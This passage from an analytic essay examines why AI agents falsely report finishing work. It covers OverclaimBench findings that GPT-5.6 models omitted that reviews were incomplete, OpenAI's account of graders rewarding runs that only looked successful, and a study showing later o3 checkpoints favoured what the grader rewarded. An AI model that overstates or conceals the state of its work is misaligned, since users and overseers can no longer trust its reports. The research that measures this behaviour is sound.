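Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which no grader rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it claimed, its scores would have been the same whether it was learning to finish the work or to say that the work was finished. The difference would appear only later, on longer tasks. Researchers with access to the training runs could compare these explanations by checking whether the model made false claims of completion during training and earned high scores for them.

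Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

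That experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader. It did not test whether this inclination causes false reports of completed work, and the researchers themselves created the conflict between grader and user. OpenAI's explanation is a developer's account of its own training. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether such pressure causes overclaiming was outside their study's scope.

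The three GPT-5.6 models were released after OpenAI's remedy of rewarding o3 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs, compared with 75% for the other nine models together. The difference comes from omissions. In 45% of their incomplete runs, the GPT-5.6 models did not mention that the review was incomplete, compared with 21% for the others. They explicitly claimed a complete review slightly less often than the others (48.4% compared with 55%).

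This pattern would fit a remedy that discouraged false statements more than silence, but other differences between the developers' models could also produce it. Smyth and colleagues found a high rate of misreporting despite the remedy, but they did not test o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without it, so their results can't show whether it reduced misreporting. Training on tasks that obviously can't be done may also teach a model little about reporting a review it could have finished but didn't.

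### Where the comparison with patients fails

Patients seldom have a complete record of their doses when asked about them, so honest errors of memory are always possible. An agent often has the relevant tool results in its context as it writes its report. If the report contradicts those results, the error is harder to attribute to forgetting, though a model can overlook text in its context.

Researchers can also rerun an agent from the same starting point and change one thing, as Smyth and colleagues did when they changed only the instruction about using subagents. A patient can't repeat the same month with a different interviewer. Researchers can't use reruns to determine why one particular report was false, because the model's output varies between runs, but they can learn which conditions make false reports more common.

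No one has shown that agents have the motives patients describe. FEM-PrEP participants said they feared scolding or removal from the trial, and researchers could compare these explanations with the women's situation. Rewards during training might also lead an agent to overstate what it did, but that wouldn't show that the agent feels embarrassed or fears a consequence when it writes a report.

Researchers can still test which instructions change the reports. Xu, Song and colleagues did this with two models. Compared with neutral instructions, urging the agent not to give up did not change one model's rate of unfaithful reports and raised the other's by seven points. Asking the agent to report failures and limitations lowered the rates by 20 and 40 points.
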